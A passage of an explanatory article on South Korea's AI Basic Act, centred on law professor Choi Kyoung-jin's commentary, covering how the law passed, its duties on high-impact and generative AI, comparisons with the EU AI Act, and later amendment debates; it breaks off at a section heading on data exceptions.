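# Choi Kyoung-jin on the passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act

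## Choi Kyoung-jin and the merging of 19 bills into one law

Choi Kyoung-jin (최경진) is a South Korean law professor at Gachon University and a commentator on the country's AI Basic Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024. The Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is formally named the Framework Act on AI Development and Establishment of Trust, and some English sources call it the AI Framework Act. In Korean practice, a framework act sets goals, institutions and general duties for a field and leaves much of the detail to lower rules, chiefly a presidential decree called the enforcement decree. Choi testified on the legislation before the Assembly passed it, explained it to foreign readers soon afterwards, and later chaired a committee of scholars studying how to amend it. His known comments date from September 2024, early 2025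 and 2026. English-language pages also spell his name Choi Kyung-jin and Kyoungjin Choi.

Before AI, he worked on the law of data and electronic commerce, and he published a book on the subject in 1998. According to the OECD's profile *Kyoungjin Choi*, he chaired the drafting committee for the 2023 revision of the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's general data protection law. He sits on an expert group on AI, data and privacy at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and has represented South Korea for years at the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. At Gachon he also directs a research centre on AI and data policy.

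Choi is president of the Korea Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, a scholarly society. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law Elects Professor Choi Kyung-jin* gives his second consecutive term as 23 December 2024 to 22 December 2026, so it began three days before the Assembly voted. The post gave him standing in the debate. He had led a drafting committee for the privacy law, but his known role in the AI Basic Act before it passed was as an expert witness.

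Choi (2026) again discussed the two statutes together in his 8 September column, *기술 대혁신 시대, 법은 무엇을 '패치'해야 하나*, describing the AI Basic Act as a law that opens the future and the Personal Information Protection Act as one that protects people's place in it.

### The bill that lapsed and the 19 that followed

An earlier attempt to pass an AI law failed in the 21st National Assembly. The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* traces the first bill to July 2020, early in that Assembly's term. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min told Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, that legislators then leaned towards a rule of "permit first, regulate later". Min said worries about generative AI, particularly deepfakes, held the bill up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* also cites uncertainty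 around the April 2024 general election. The bill never reached a floor vote and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended, as pending bills do in Korea.

Members of the 22nd Assembly began filing AI bills again as soon as it opened in mid-2024. Ten were pending by 24 September, when the science and communications committee held the new Assembly's first public hearing on AI law. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) described broad agreement that the country needed a law, but a split over its emphasis. The ruling People Power Party put industrial promotion first, while the opposition Democratic Party put more weight on safety rules and trustworthiness. Companies, meanwhile, were dealing with several ministries, each pursuing its own AI policy.

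Choi, one of the experts at the hearing, advised the Assembly to legislate only the most basic principles common to all sectors and to leave specific rules to each field. Bae Kyung-hoon of LG's AI research institute similarly argued for minimal standards that the Assembly could refine later. Yoo Seung-ik, of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted effective enforcement measures in the law itself.

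The number of bills kept growing. Yoo's organisation, the lawyers' group Minbyun and two digital rights organisations listed 11 on 31 October in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a joint opinion on the legislation. By the time the committee voted in late November, there were 19. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Shin & Kim, classifies five as ruling-party bills, twelve as opposition bills and two as joint. The Future of Privacy Forum counts 20 bills, but Choi, Shin & Kim and the press all say 19 were merged.

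The 19 bills were less divided than their number suggests. Two ruling-party members, Ahn Cheol-soo and Kim Seong-won, and one Democrat, Cho In-cheol, had filed bills under the same title, on fostering the AI industry and securing trust. Another ruling-party member, Jeong Jeom-sik, had filed one whose title the final Act repeats almost word for word. Members of both parties had therefore proposed both halves of the eventual law, promotion and trust, well before the merger. By Andrews's account, the remaining disputes were mostly over which government body would oversee enforcement and how far regulation should reach.

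### From rival bills to one text

South Korea's National Assembly normally refers competing bills to the standing committee for their field, where a subcommittee combines them into one text. The committee then proposes that text in its own name as an "alternative bill" and drops the originals, so the full Assembly votes on a single bill. Before that vote, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks the bill's wording and its consistency with other statutes.

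Choi Min-hee, who chaired the science committee and sponsored one of the 19 bills, had called for a single merged bill at the September hearing. A subcommittee merged the bills in November. The full committee unanimously approved the result on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

A week later, on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The judiciary committee took up the AI bill on 17 December. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that members agreed the law should pass quickly but found many problems with it.

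Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, criticised the clause that exempts AI for national defence or security from the Act. A presidential decree would define the exempt systems, and Kim thought this could exclude almost anything. He asked whether the state might use such systems to track lawmakers' locations, as it had just done during what he called the insurrection. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the Assembly could pass a separate law for defence if it needed one.

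Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to Article 40, which lets the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) investigate suspected violations. Park said the alternative bill contained investigation powers missing from the original text. When a committee merges bills, it can add a clause that no sponsor filed and no witness discussed. Much of the Act's enforcement depends on Article 40.

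The third dispute was between ministries. Jeong Hyang-mi, a culture ministry official, asked for a clause requiring generative AI businesses to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called this unacceptable and said the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. Yoo told the committee that the government had settled the question that morning and that Jeong had not gone through the proper hierarchy. The committee approved the bill without the disclosure clause.

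The full Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December, with 260 of 264 lawmakers in favour. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, leaving a year to prepare before it took effect.

Soon after promulgation, Choi described the Act's passage in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a body for people who work in data protection. He wrote that the Act integrated 19 bills and passed "with overwhelming bipartisan support despite political turmoil", referring to the martial law declaration and the impeachment. The vote confirms the bipartisan support. The word "despite" needs some care, because the parties had reached their deal in committee a week before martial law. The crisis threatened the timetable, and perhaps the Assembly's attention, rather than the deal itself.

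His account covers the merger and the vote in a single sentence, and it also leaves out how much the parties had postponed. They left defence to a possible later law, copyright to existing laws, and the detailed scope of high-impact AI to the enforcement decree. The 260 votes seem to be stronger evidence that legislators agreed on having a basic law than that they agreed on what it should require. In September, Choi had advised enacting general principles and leaving the rest for later. The compromise was similar, though nothing shows that the committee was following him in particular.

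Choi still considered the enactment timely in September 2026. Introducing a textbook he edited, he wrote that South Korea's adoption of the world's second basic law on AI reflected the demands of the age. Bang (2026) published Choi's text in *인공지능의 법과 정책...각계 전문가 34명 저술*.

### What the Act contains

On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) summarised the Act under three headings: a system of institutions, support for industry, and a foundation of trust for high-impact and generative AI.

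The science ministry administers the Act and draws up a national AI plan every three years. The president chairs the National AI Committee, which sits above the ministry and has a majority of private-sector members. The Act gave a statutory basis to the committee, which had started work in September 2024, and to an AI Safety Institute and a policy centre. It also provides for state support for research, technical standards, training data, data centres, regional clusters, start-ups and skilled staff.

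The duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers both those who develop and provide AI and those who offer products or services using it. Most of the duties depend on two definitions. Generative AI is AI that produces text, sound, images or other content by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operates in an area on a statutory list. Choi counts 11 such areas. The English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows what that number includes. Ten entries name a field:

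- energy supply
- drinking water
- health services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- decisions such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of school pupils

The eleventh entry is open and lets the enforcement decree add other areas.

Shin & Kim's article-by-article outline makes it possible to set each duty in the 2024 text beside its penalty.

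| Article | Duty | Fine of up to 30 million won |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI | Yes, directly |
| 31(2)–(3) | Label AI-generated output, including realistic fakes | Only for defying a ministry order |
| 32 | Assess and reduce risks in systems above a computing threshold, and report to the ministry | Only for defying a ministry order |
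| 33 | Check in advance whether a system is high-impact, with the option of asking the ministry | None listed |
| 34 | For high-impact AI, manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Only for defying a ministry order |
| 35 | Try to assess the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights | None listed |
| 36 | For large foreign operators without a Korean base, appoint a domestic representative | Yes, directly |

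A business that fails to label a deepfake is therefore fined only if it disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct the violation. The ministry has to investigate under Article 40 before it issues the order. The maximum fine of 30 million won was worth about 21,000 US dollars in early 2025.

Choi's article describes the fines correctly but is less exact on Article 35, where he writes of "an obligation" to evaluate effects on fundamental rights in advance. As Shin & Kim and the Future of Privacy Forum both point out, the Act requires operators only to endeavour to do so. The incentive is commercial, because state bodies are to give priority to assessed products.

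Commentators disagree about whether the Act distinguishes between kinds of operator when it sets obligations. Choi and the Future of Privacy Forum say it does not, while Shin & Kim treat developers and deployers as having different duties. A later proposal supports Choi's reading, at least on labelling. In July 2026 Ahn Cheol-soo, who had sponsored one of the 19 bills, filed an amendment to divide the labelling duty between developers and deployers, which would have little purpose if the Act already did so clearly.

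The text in force differs slightly from the one the Assembly approved in 2024. A first amending act followed on 1 October 2025. The Assembly passed another at the end of December, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the December amendment renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, widened its membership and mandate, defined "training data" and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. The official contents lists from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) and the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) show three new articles, all in the chapter on industry, on research institutes and on help with the cost of using AI products. The articles on operators' duties kept their numbers and headings.

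Digital Today reported in January 2026 that the science ministry would not impose fines under the AI Basic Act for at least a year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

Assembly members filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, and all nine were still pending in early August. Four came from sponsors of the original 19 bills. One of those four, from Lee Hun-ki, would state explicitly that developers may train AI on non-personal data.

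## Promoting industry and building trust in the same law

Six weeks after the vote, Choi explained the thinking behind the Act's design to Brian Yap, whose article appeared in Asia Business Law Journal on 7 February 2025. Yap quotes only one sentence of the explanation directly, and the rest is paraphrase or unattributed background.

### Two foreign models

By Yap's account, Choi said South Korea had two main models in mind. One was the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and places duties on high-risk ones. The other was self-regulation in the United States, which has no general federal law on AI. Choi said South Korea found the American approach hard to copy because South Korea is less competitive in AI than the United States and has a different legal system.

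Yap writes, without citing Choi, that Korean law resembles the civil law of continental Europe, but that there were fears Europe's strict rules would hold back the Korean AI industry. Choi may well have made both points, since his conclusion depends on them. Yap quotes him directly as concluding that South Korea chose binding rules "less stringent than the EU's" and, following the American approach, encouraged AI to develop autonomously. The lawyer Hwan Kyoung Ko, also a witness at the September 2024 hearing, gave Yap a different explanation for the lighter rules, pointing to South Korea's optimism about AI and its greater social acceptance of the technology.

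Parliamentary minutes support the claim about the two models. Yang Seung-yub of the Korea Labor Institute reviewed them for *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), an article on the Act and social security. In September 2024 the lawmaker Lee Hae-min described the bills as a fight between European regulation and American promotion, and asked for balance. Kang Do-hyun, a vice minister of science, said the European law was a set of lists and hard to enforce.

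Yang also finds that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI influenced the Act's definition of generative AI. That order made safety evaluations compulsory for companies developing AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the American model was closer to pure self-regulation when Choi described it than when the Assembly studied it.

The point about competitiveness is harder to follow, because a weaker industry might seem to be a reason for fewer rules than the Americans have, not more. It makes better sense as a reason for state support, which needs institutions and budgets. It also doesn't distinguish South Korea from Europe. One reviewer of Jungmi Bang's *Regulatory Governance of AI in the Generative AI Era* (2026), which compares the South Korean and European laws, observed that neither place has companies to match the American giants. The difference between them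 in this argument is the judgement that rules as strict as Europe's would burden Korean industry too much.

### Broad support and narrow duties

In his article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Choi wrote that the Act's promotional provisions cover AI in general, the systems built on it and the technology behind it, while its regulation "primarily targets high-impact and generative AI". AI in the general sense means any electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning or judgement.

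The word "primarily" matters because Article 32 also places safety duties on systems trained with computation above a threshold, whatever their use. A draft enforcement decree of September 2025 set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank.

Take a small Korean company that sells shops a program for predicting how much stock to order. The program learns from past sales, so it counts as AI. Several articles open support to the company:

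- Article 15 provides for a central platform of training data, free to the private sector in most cases.
- Article 17 gives small and medium-sized firms priority in support policies.
- Article 18 covers training, finance and commercial help for start-ups.
- Article 24 provides for facilities where companies can test new technology.

The shops could benefit too, because Article 16 lets the state help businesses with the cost of adopting AI. Most of these provisions authorise support but do not guarantee it to any particular applicant.

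The same company has to do very little in return. Its program generates no content, works outside the listed high-impact areas and falls far below the computing threshold in Article 32. Of the operators' duties in Articles 31 to 36, only Article 33 applies, under which the company checks in advance whether its product is high-impact. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise calls the obligations on most operators minimal.

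If the company added a feature that writes advertisements, it would have to tell users that the product uses generative AI and label the output. If it made a version for screening job applicants, it might have to meet all the duties in Article 34. It would still be eligible for the same support with either change.

### How much lighter than the European law

The table sets the EU AI Act beside the Korean Act as the Assembly passed it, using the accounts by Yap and Yang.

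| | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A category of prohibited AI | None |
| AI with specific duties | High-risk AI, certain other types, general-purpose models | High-impact AI, generative AI, systems above a computing threshold |
| Who carries the duties | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors, with different duties for each | AI business operators |
| Maximum fine | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or 35 million euros | 30 million won |
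| Length | 113 articles and 13 annexes | 43 articles |

At the exchange rates in Yap's article, Europe's maximum fine of 35 million euros was more than 1,700 times Korea's maximum of 30 million won. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the European maximum applies to prohibited AI, a category the Korean Act lacks. Europe's maximum fines for other violations are lower, though still in the millions of euros. The Korean maximum is also the same for companies of any size, so it can hardly worry a multinational.

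The lack of bans seems to me the larger difference.

A business in South Korea can offer AI systems that Europe prohibits, unless another Korean law forbids them. But the Korean Act may be stricter in its reach abroad. It applies to conduct outside the country that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks this could reach further than the European law.

Choi is therefore right that the Act is less stringent than Europe's. The comparison with the United States is weaker, because South Korea now has binding national duties and a state plan for the industry. He probably used "autonomous" development to mean the voluntary measures in Articles 27 to 30, such as ethical principles, private ethics committees and optional certification.

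### Objections from industry and from rights

Korean internet companies objected within days of the vote. On 31 December 2024, their association's research institute published a paper whose title included the phrase "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

ITIF made a more detailed case in September 2025. It approves of the national strategy and most of the industrial support, although it would stop favouring small firms. But it argues that the regulatory part undermines the other two, and that putting all three in one statute makes any mistake more damaging. People can strip labels from AI-generated content, and a label does nothing about the disinformation or deepfake itself. A computing threshold measures the resources spent on training, but later adjustments that need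 few resources can greatly change a model's effects. ITIF thinks Articles 33 to 35 test whether a company has completed the right paperwork rather than whether its system works safely. It wants each ministry to set measurable standards for its own sector and the AI Safety Institute to test systems already in use.

ITIF accepts that the state should promote AI, but denies that rules lighter than Europe's are light enough to leave that promotion unharmed. Choi's asymmetry answers part of this objection. ITIF worries that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover statistical models in spreadsheets, but for the stock-ordering program, being covered means access to support and almost no duties. The worry is more justified in the listed areas, where a simple spreadsheet model for ranking loan applicants might count as high-impact AI.

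Choi and ITIF are close on sector rules, since Choi advised the Assembly in 2024 to leave specific rules to each field. In his known comments, he does not address ITIF's points about labels and computing. ITIF has not shown that the harm occurred, because it was writing four months before the Act took effect, from the text and a draft decree. The science ministry has since delayed fines for at least a year, which is close to what ITIF recommended.

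Yang makes the opposite objection. Yang agrees with Choi that the Act mixes the European and American models but places it nearer the American one, because its provisions for industry are detailed and those for basic rights are abstract. The ethical guidelines are not binding, and people who object when notified that a service uses AI can only go without the service. Yang's main criticism is that the Act has no effective way to stop a system that violates basic rights before anyone uses it, as Europe's bans are meant to do.

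Yang's main example is welfare. The government's system for finding households in need draws on information such as employment and unpaid phone bills. If officials let AI choose recipients or detect fraud, a biased system could deprive people of money they live on. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, systems that decide on such benefits should count as high-risk. The Korean Act doesn't mention social security, but its entry on decisions by public bodies probably covers many of these systems. Even when it does, operators need only try to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

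It is disputed whether the risk to industry should determine how strict the law is. Choi's 2025 article lists protecting citizens' rights and dignity among the Act's aims, alongside national competitiveness, but stating that aim does not show that the Act's duties achieve it.

A law can burden companies with paperwork and still protect people poorly, so criticism from both sides does not mean that the Assembly found the right balance. ITIF and Yang both doubt that notices do much good, and both want more specific content for each sector.

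Lawmakers have continued to seek both looser and stricter rules since the Act took effect. Among the nine amendment bills that Ahn Se-jun described in August 2026, one from Kim Woo-young would exempt simple AI-assisted editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok, would add AI used to assign and manage workers to the high-impact list.

The government wants the Act to guide other legislation. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said in November that ministries would follow a common direction centred on the Act when writing their own laws, as Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*. Ha wanted to give companies predictability and reassure the public. ITIF had warned against giving that committee power over regulation, arguing that individual ministries know their sectors better.

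### Choi's September 2026 column

Choi returned to the question on 8 September 2026, in the first of a series of columns for the news site ZDNet Korea. He called the choice between regulation and promotion an outdated dichotomy. He had paired the AI Basic Act, as the law for the future, with the Personal Information Protection Act, as the law for people, and he wanted the two to come together in a single legal order. He asked for institutions that make innovation possible and for practical remedies when something goes wrong, instead of law that puts punishment and bans first.

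Choi thought the privacy law still needed work. He wrote that controls based on consent alone are inadequate for the way AI uses data, and that lawmakers should stop treating data protection and data use as a zero-sum trade-off. He also defended legislating before every danger is known, comparing it to earthquake-resistant design, which is useless if it starts after the earthquake.

Pairing the two laws partly answers Yang's criticism. Yang notes that Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act already gives people rights of consent and information concerning AI. But that law protects people through their data, so it would do little for someone injured by a faulty machine that used no personal information. It also doesn't contain the general bans on AI uses that Yang finds lacking. The column is a weaker answer to ITIF, which objects to particular duties. Even if regulation and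 promotion are not opposites in principle, a company still has to label its output and bear the cost.

Choi kept to the same theme in his later writing. His next column, *프런티어 AI 시대, 한국 답은 검증 가능한 가속* (20 September), presents "verifiable acceleration" as South Korea's answer to the age of frontier AI. In October, he argued that any case for granting AI legal personality should rest on the benefit to people, not on AI's resemblance to them.

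The September column mostly continues the view he gave Yap, that law should support the industry without relying chiefly on prohibition. In February 2025 he placed the Act between a strict European model and a freer American one, but by September 2026 he was looking to a second Korean statute for much of the protection. His call for practical remedies is also new. The orders and fines that enforce the AI Basic Act do not compensate people harmed by an AI system.

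## The uncertain meaning of "high-impact AI"

The National Assembly's science committee held another hearing on AI on 25 February 2025, two months after the vote. Choi told the hearing that the problem lay in "the uncertainty of concepts like high-impact or 'significant impact'", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The newspaper quotes only that one sentence from him, but the Act does define high-impact AI partly by its significant impact without defining "significant".

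### Two conditions and several duties

The definition in Article 2(4) has two conditions, a listed area and a significant effect or risk, and both leave room for doubt.

Some entries on the list are fairly clear, such as the one on running nuclear facilities. The entry on hiring and lending is looser. It covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, and it gives hiring and loan screening only as examples. The word "significant" therefore applies twice to a hiring system, and companies have to guess what else the entry covers. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (Jeong, 2026) presents a guide to the definition by Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the firm Yoon & Yang. Lee considers the hiring and lending entry the widest in practice and thinks it could cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

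The Asia Business Daily's report on the hearing lists Articles 30, 31, 34 and 35 as the responsibilities of high-impact operators, but they are not equally binding. The newspaper describes Article 30 as prior inspection and certification, although its official title refers to "support" for them and certification is optional. Article 31 requires operators to notify users, but Article 35 does not require an impact assessment. Article 34 sets out most of what operators must do, including explaining the main criteria behind a result and outlining the training data.

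The newspaper's list leaves out the advance check in Article 33, although the duties are hard to apply without it. The science ministry instructs companies to decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact before asking the ministry to confirm. Companies therefore have to deal with the uncertainty Choi complained of before any official does.

### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

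In an invented case, a developer sells a car parts manufacturer a program that scores job applications. Four hundred people apply for a job, the program ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications.

Hiring is on the Act's list. It doesn't matter that making car parts is not, because the test is what the AI does, not the company's industry. Lee also uses a car-parts company to make this point.

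It takes more judgement to decide whether the effect is significant. According to Lee, the factors in the science ministry's guideline are how far a risk extends, how serious it is, how often it might arise, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a person really intervenes. Here the program has in effect rejected 380 people whose applications nobody read, which looks significant even if the recruiter signs the final decision. Lee warns that having a person merely approve the program's ranking is unlikely to take a system outside the definition. A program that only corrected spelling mistakes in CVs would operate in the same area but would probably not count as high-impact.

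If the recruiter instead reads all 400 applications and treats the score as one consideration among several, the answer is much less clear, because someone would have to find out how much the scores influenced the recruiter. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, asked for clearer criteria for such cases (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

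Timing is also a problem, because Article 33 requires the developer to do the check before supplying the program, while the manufacturer decides how the recruiter uses it. The developer would have to judge from the use it expects, and perhaps restrict other uses in the contract.

The developer almost certainly owes the duties, since it supplies AI to others, but it is unclear whether the car-parts manufacturer does. Kang gave the example of a financial company that builds its own AI to screen loans. Because it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally, it might argue that it does not "provide" AI and so is not an AI business operator. Kang did not endorse this reading, but wanted the government to rule it out. The manufacturer could similarly argue that it offers applicants a job, not an AI service.

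If that argument succeeded, the developer's notice under Article 31 might reach only the manufacturer, as the program's user, and the applicants might never learn that a program had ranked them. Kang stressed that loan applicants need to know about the AI before they can challenge a result or ask for a remedy, and the same is surely true of job applicants.

If the manufacturer is an operator after all, both companies may face Article 34, and it is unclear how they should divide the work. The developer knows the training data, while the manufacturer knows what the recruiter did with the ranking. Kum Sun Kim, a lawyer at Microsoft Korea, raised this problem with Yap in early 2025. CCIA (2025), an American association of technology companies, later asked the ministry to set separate duties for those who build a system and those who put it into a service. Lee advises companies that buy AI to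 secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and the documents behind it.

### Choi's warning to lawyers

Choi had expected such questions to reach law firms. In Yap's article of 7 February 2025, he warned that compliance with the Act "becomes an issue" for lawyers whose clients or affiliated companies develop or provide high-impact AI products or services. He thought lawyers therefore needed to understand the Act's obligations. Hwan Kyoung Ko told Yap that a law firm was unlikely to fall under the Act merely for using AI in its own legal work.

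Tae Uk Kang of Bae, Kim & Lee described already getting many detailed inquiries about what individual provisions meant and how they would apply. Lee Keun-woo had heard questions from clients in semiconductors, batteries, cloud services and gaming.

A large company can pay for this advice more easily than a small one. In December 2025 the Startup Alliance surveyed 101 South Korean AI start-ups, and 98% did not feel ready to comply with the Act. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports this result in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The survey measured readiness for the whole Act, so the definition of high-impact AI can explain only part of the result.

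### The Amendment Research Committee

Choi's association formed an AI Basic Act Amendment Research Committee on 25 February 2025, the day of the hearing. The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reported that the committee had 65 experts in five subcommittees. Choi chaired the general subcommittee. The committee was to study the Act's scope and duties, ways to make investigations and sanctions more reasonable, and special provisions to support innovation.

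Many in the AI industry hoped that the work would remove regulation from the Act. The association's remit was more modest, since it could rationalise sanctions without abolishing them. The science ministry seems to have welcomed the effort. A senior official told the newspaper that the association was trying to define unclear terms such as "high-impact", and that the ministry would also listen to industry and civic groups.

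The committee has no known published proposals. It may have influenced the ministry in private, but nothing links a particular clause of the enforcement decree to its work, and its members did not necessarily share Choi's views. Choi is not known to have commented on the decree's criteria for high-impact AI. Bang reported that when Choi introduced his textbook in September 2026, he mentioned hiring and loan screening among the everyday uses of AI and asked who should pay for the harm AI causes. In his column that month, Choi promised to discuss people's rights when algorithms make decisions about them. He did not return to his complaint about "significant impact" in either text.

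### Complaints, inspections and the grace period

Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, shared Choi's concern at the February hearing but drew a more definite conclusion. He wanted the promotional provisions to take effect first and the regulatory ones to follow in stages, after a grace period of two to three years. Park argued that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that starting with the rules could burden the whole industry.

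Park also doubted that subordinate rules would settle the definition. If the government filled in the details by decree, or case by case during enforcement, companies might struggle to react quickly as the technology changed. This is a fair objection to relying on the decree, but it leaves few alternatives, because a precise definition in the Act itself would be even slower to change.

Park also worried about Article 40(2), which allows officials to enter a company's premises and examine its books and documents. A complaint or report is enough to start an investigation, so a competitor could trigger one with a false claim. The ministry had promised to use the power as little as possible, and Park asked it to be careful not to infringe operators' rights during inspections.

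In September 2024, in The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*, Yoo Seung-ik had asked the Assembly to specify who would have to obey the law, what they would have to do, and where people could complain when AI affected their rights. Yoo also thought the bills lacked a proper supervisory system and noted that the National Human Rights Commission had recommended an independent one.

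The complaint route that worries Park is close to something Yoo asked for. A rejected applicant who suspects the car-parts manufacturer can report it to the ministry, which can investigate and order a correction, though the order would not compensate the applicant or reopen the job. Removing this route would protect companies from malicious reports but leave affected people with even less recourse. Screening complaints before sending inspectors would be a better answer to Park's objection.

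Park had asked to postpone the Act's regulatory provisions, and at least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. The government's grace period of at least a year covers only fines and most investigations, so the duties already apply. Lee Keun-woo tells companies to document their Article 33 check even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove they did it.

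Seungmin Helen Lee opposes extending the grace period and recommends phased enforcement and higher penalties. The current delay makes Article 40 even weaker for the rejected applicant, because the ministry now investigates only exceptional cases and it is hard to know whether an unfair ranking would count as one.

### Legislating first and refining later

The science ministry defended the Act by saying that AI was developing too fast to wait. The senior official who welcomed the association's work said the government had chosen to enact the law first and supplement it with amendments or decrees. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry had given the Assembly's judiciary committee a similar answer in December 2024.

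Choi had advised something similar, but the approach is harder to defend where a general term decides which companies have duties. It also requires the details to be published in time, and they were late. The ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but did not do so until 8 September. A 40-day consultation on a revised draft began on 12 November, so companies had about a month after the consultation ended before the Act took effect.

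Under the September draft, the ministry was to consider how widely a system is used, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and the particular features of the area. In July 2026, Helen Lee still found the definition unclear. The National Human Rights Commission had warned that the decree's vagueness would probably create gaps and loopholes that let companies escape regulation, while companies fear that a vague definition will cover them.

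### What remains unsettled

The guideline resolves part of Choi's complaint. Companies now know that an AI system's area of use does not by itself make it high-impact, that the ministry weighs significance separately, and that human involvement has to be real. A free support desk can advise them but will not decide for them. They can also apply to the ministry online for confirmation, but the reply can take a long time, so Lee Keun-woo advises companies to allow for this in their launch schedules.

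This settles the clearest cases, such as the recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications. Some vagueness in borderline cases is probably unavoidable, because a definition without the word "significant" would treat the spelling checker and the ranking program alike. But the doubts Kang listed in November 2026 include common commercial uses. It is unclear whether the hiring and lending entry covers insurance pricing, automated investment or personnel decisions after hiring. Kang reported that some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

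At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent can take many steps in a short time, which makes it hard to find which one went wrong. Jeong said the Act did not adequately address how to divide responsibility between developers and operators or how to compensate victims, two issues Yoo had raised before it passed. Jeong wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, but also asked the Assembly to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before adopting it.

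The Act's amendments have mostly dealt with other matters. The December 2025 amendment strengthened support for vulnerable groups, according to Yoo's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (2025). A draft decree to carry out parts of it would count jobseekers as a vulnerable group, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The category is for people who have difficulty using AI products, not for people whom AI has assessed, such as the rejected applicants. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported another amendment in October, on sharing training data. When the Act had been in force for six months, industry was still raising the criteria for high-impact AI as an issue, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

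Two of the amendment bills that Ahn Se-jun described in August 2026 come closer to addressing the problem. Jeon Jong-deok's bill covers the use of AI to manage employees and others who provide labour, and it would settle one of Kang's questions about which areas the Act covers. But the bill applies to AI with a "significant" effect on management decisions, so companies would still have to interpret the word Choi objected to.

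Kim Seong-won's bill would have the state designate which AI models could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This would give developers more certainty than a test they apply themselves, but it would not clarify the status of ordinary hiring software.

The bills compete with many others. Members of the current Assembly have filed 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate, as Jo reported in November. The government plans to centre AI legislation on the Act and reserve separate statutes for gaps such as defence, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026). Any clearer definition of high-impact AI is therefore likely to come through the Act, its decree or the ministry's guideline.

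## The data exceptions Choi asked for before the vote

Choi wanted the AI Basic Act to keep to general principles, but he was more specific about data. At the National Assembly's hearing on 24 September 2024, three months before the vote, he asked for three special exceptions to make it easier to train AI on personal information, copyrighted works and government records. The Asia Business Daily, which covered his testimony, does not mention which statute he thought should contain them.

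### Three requests

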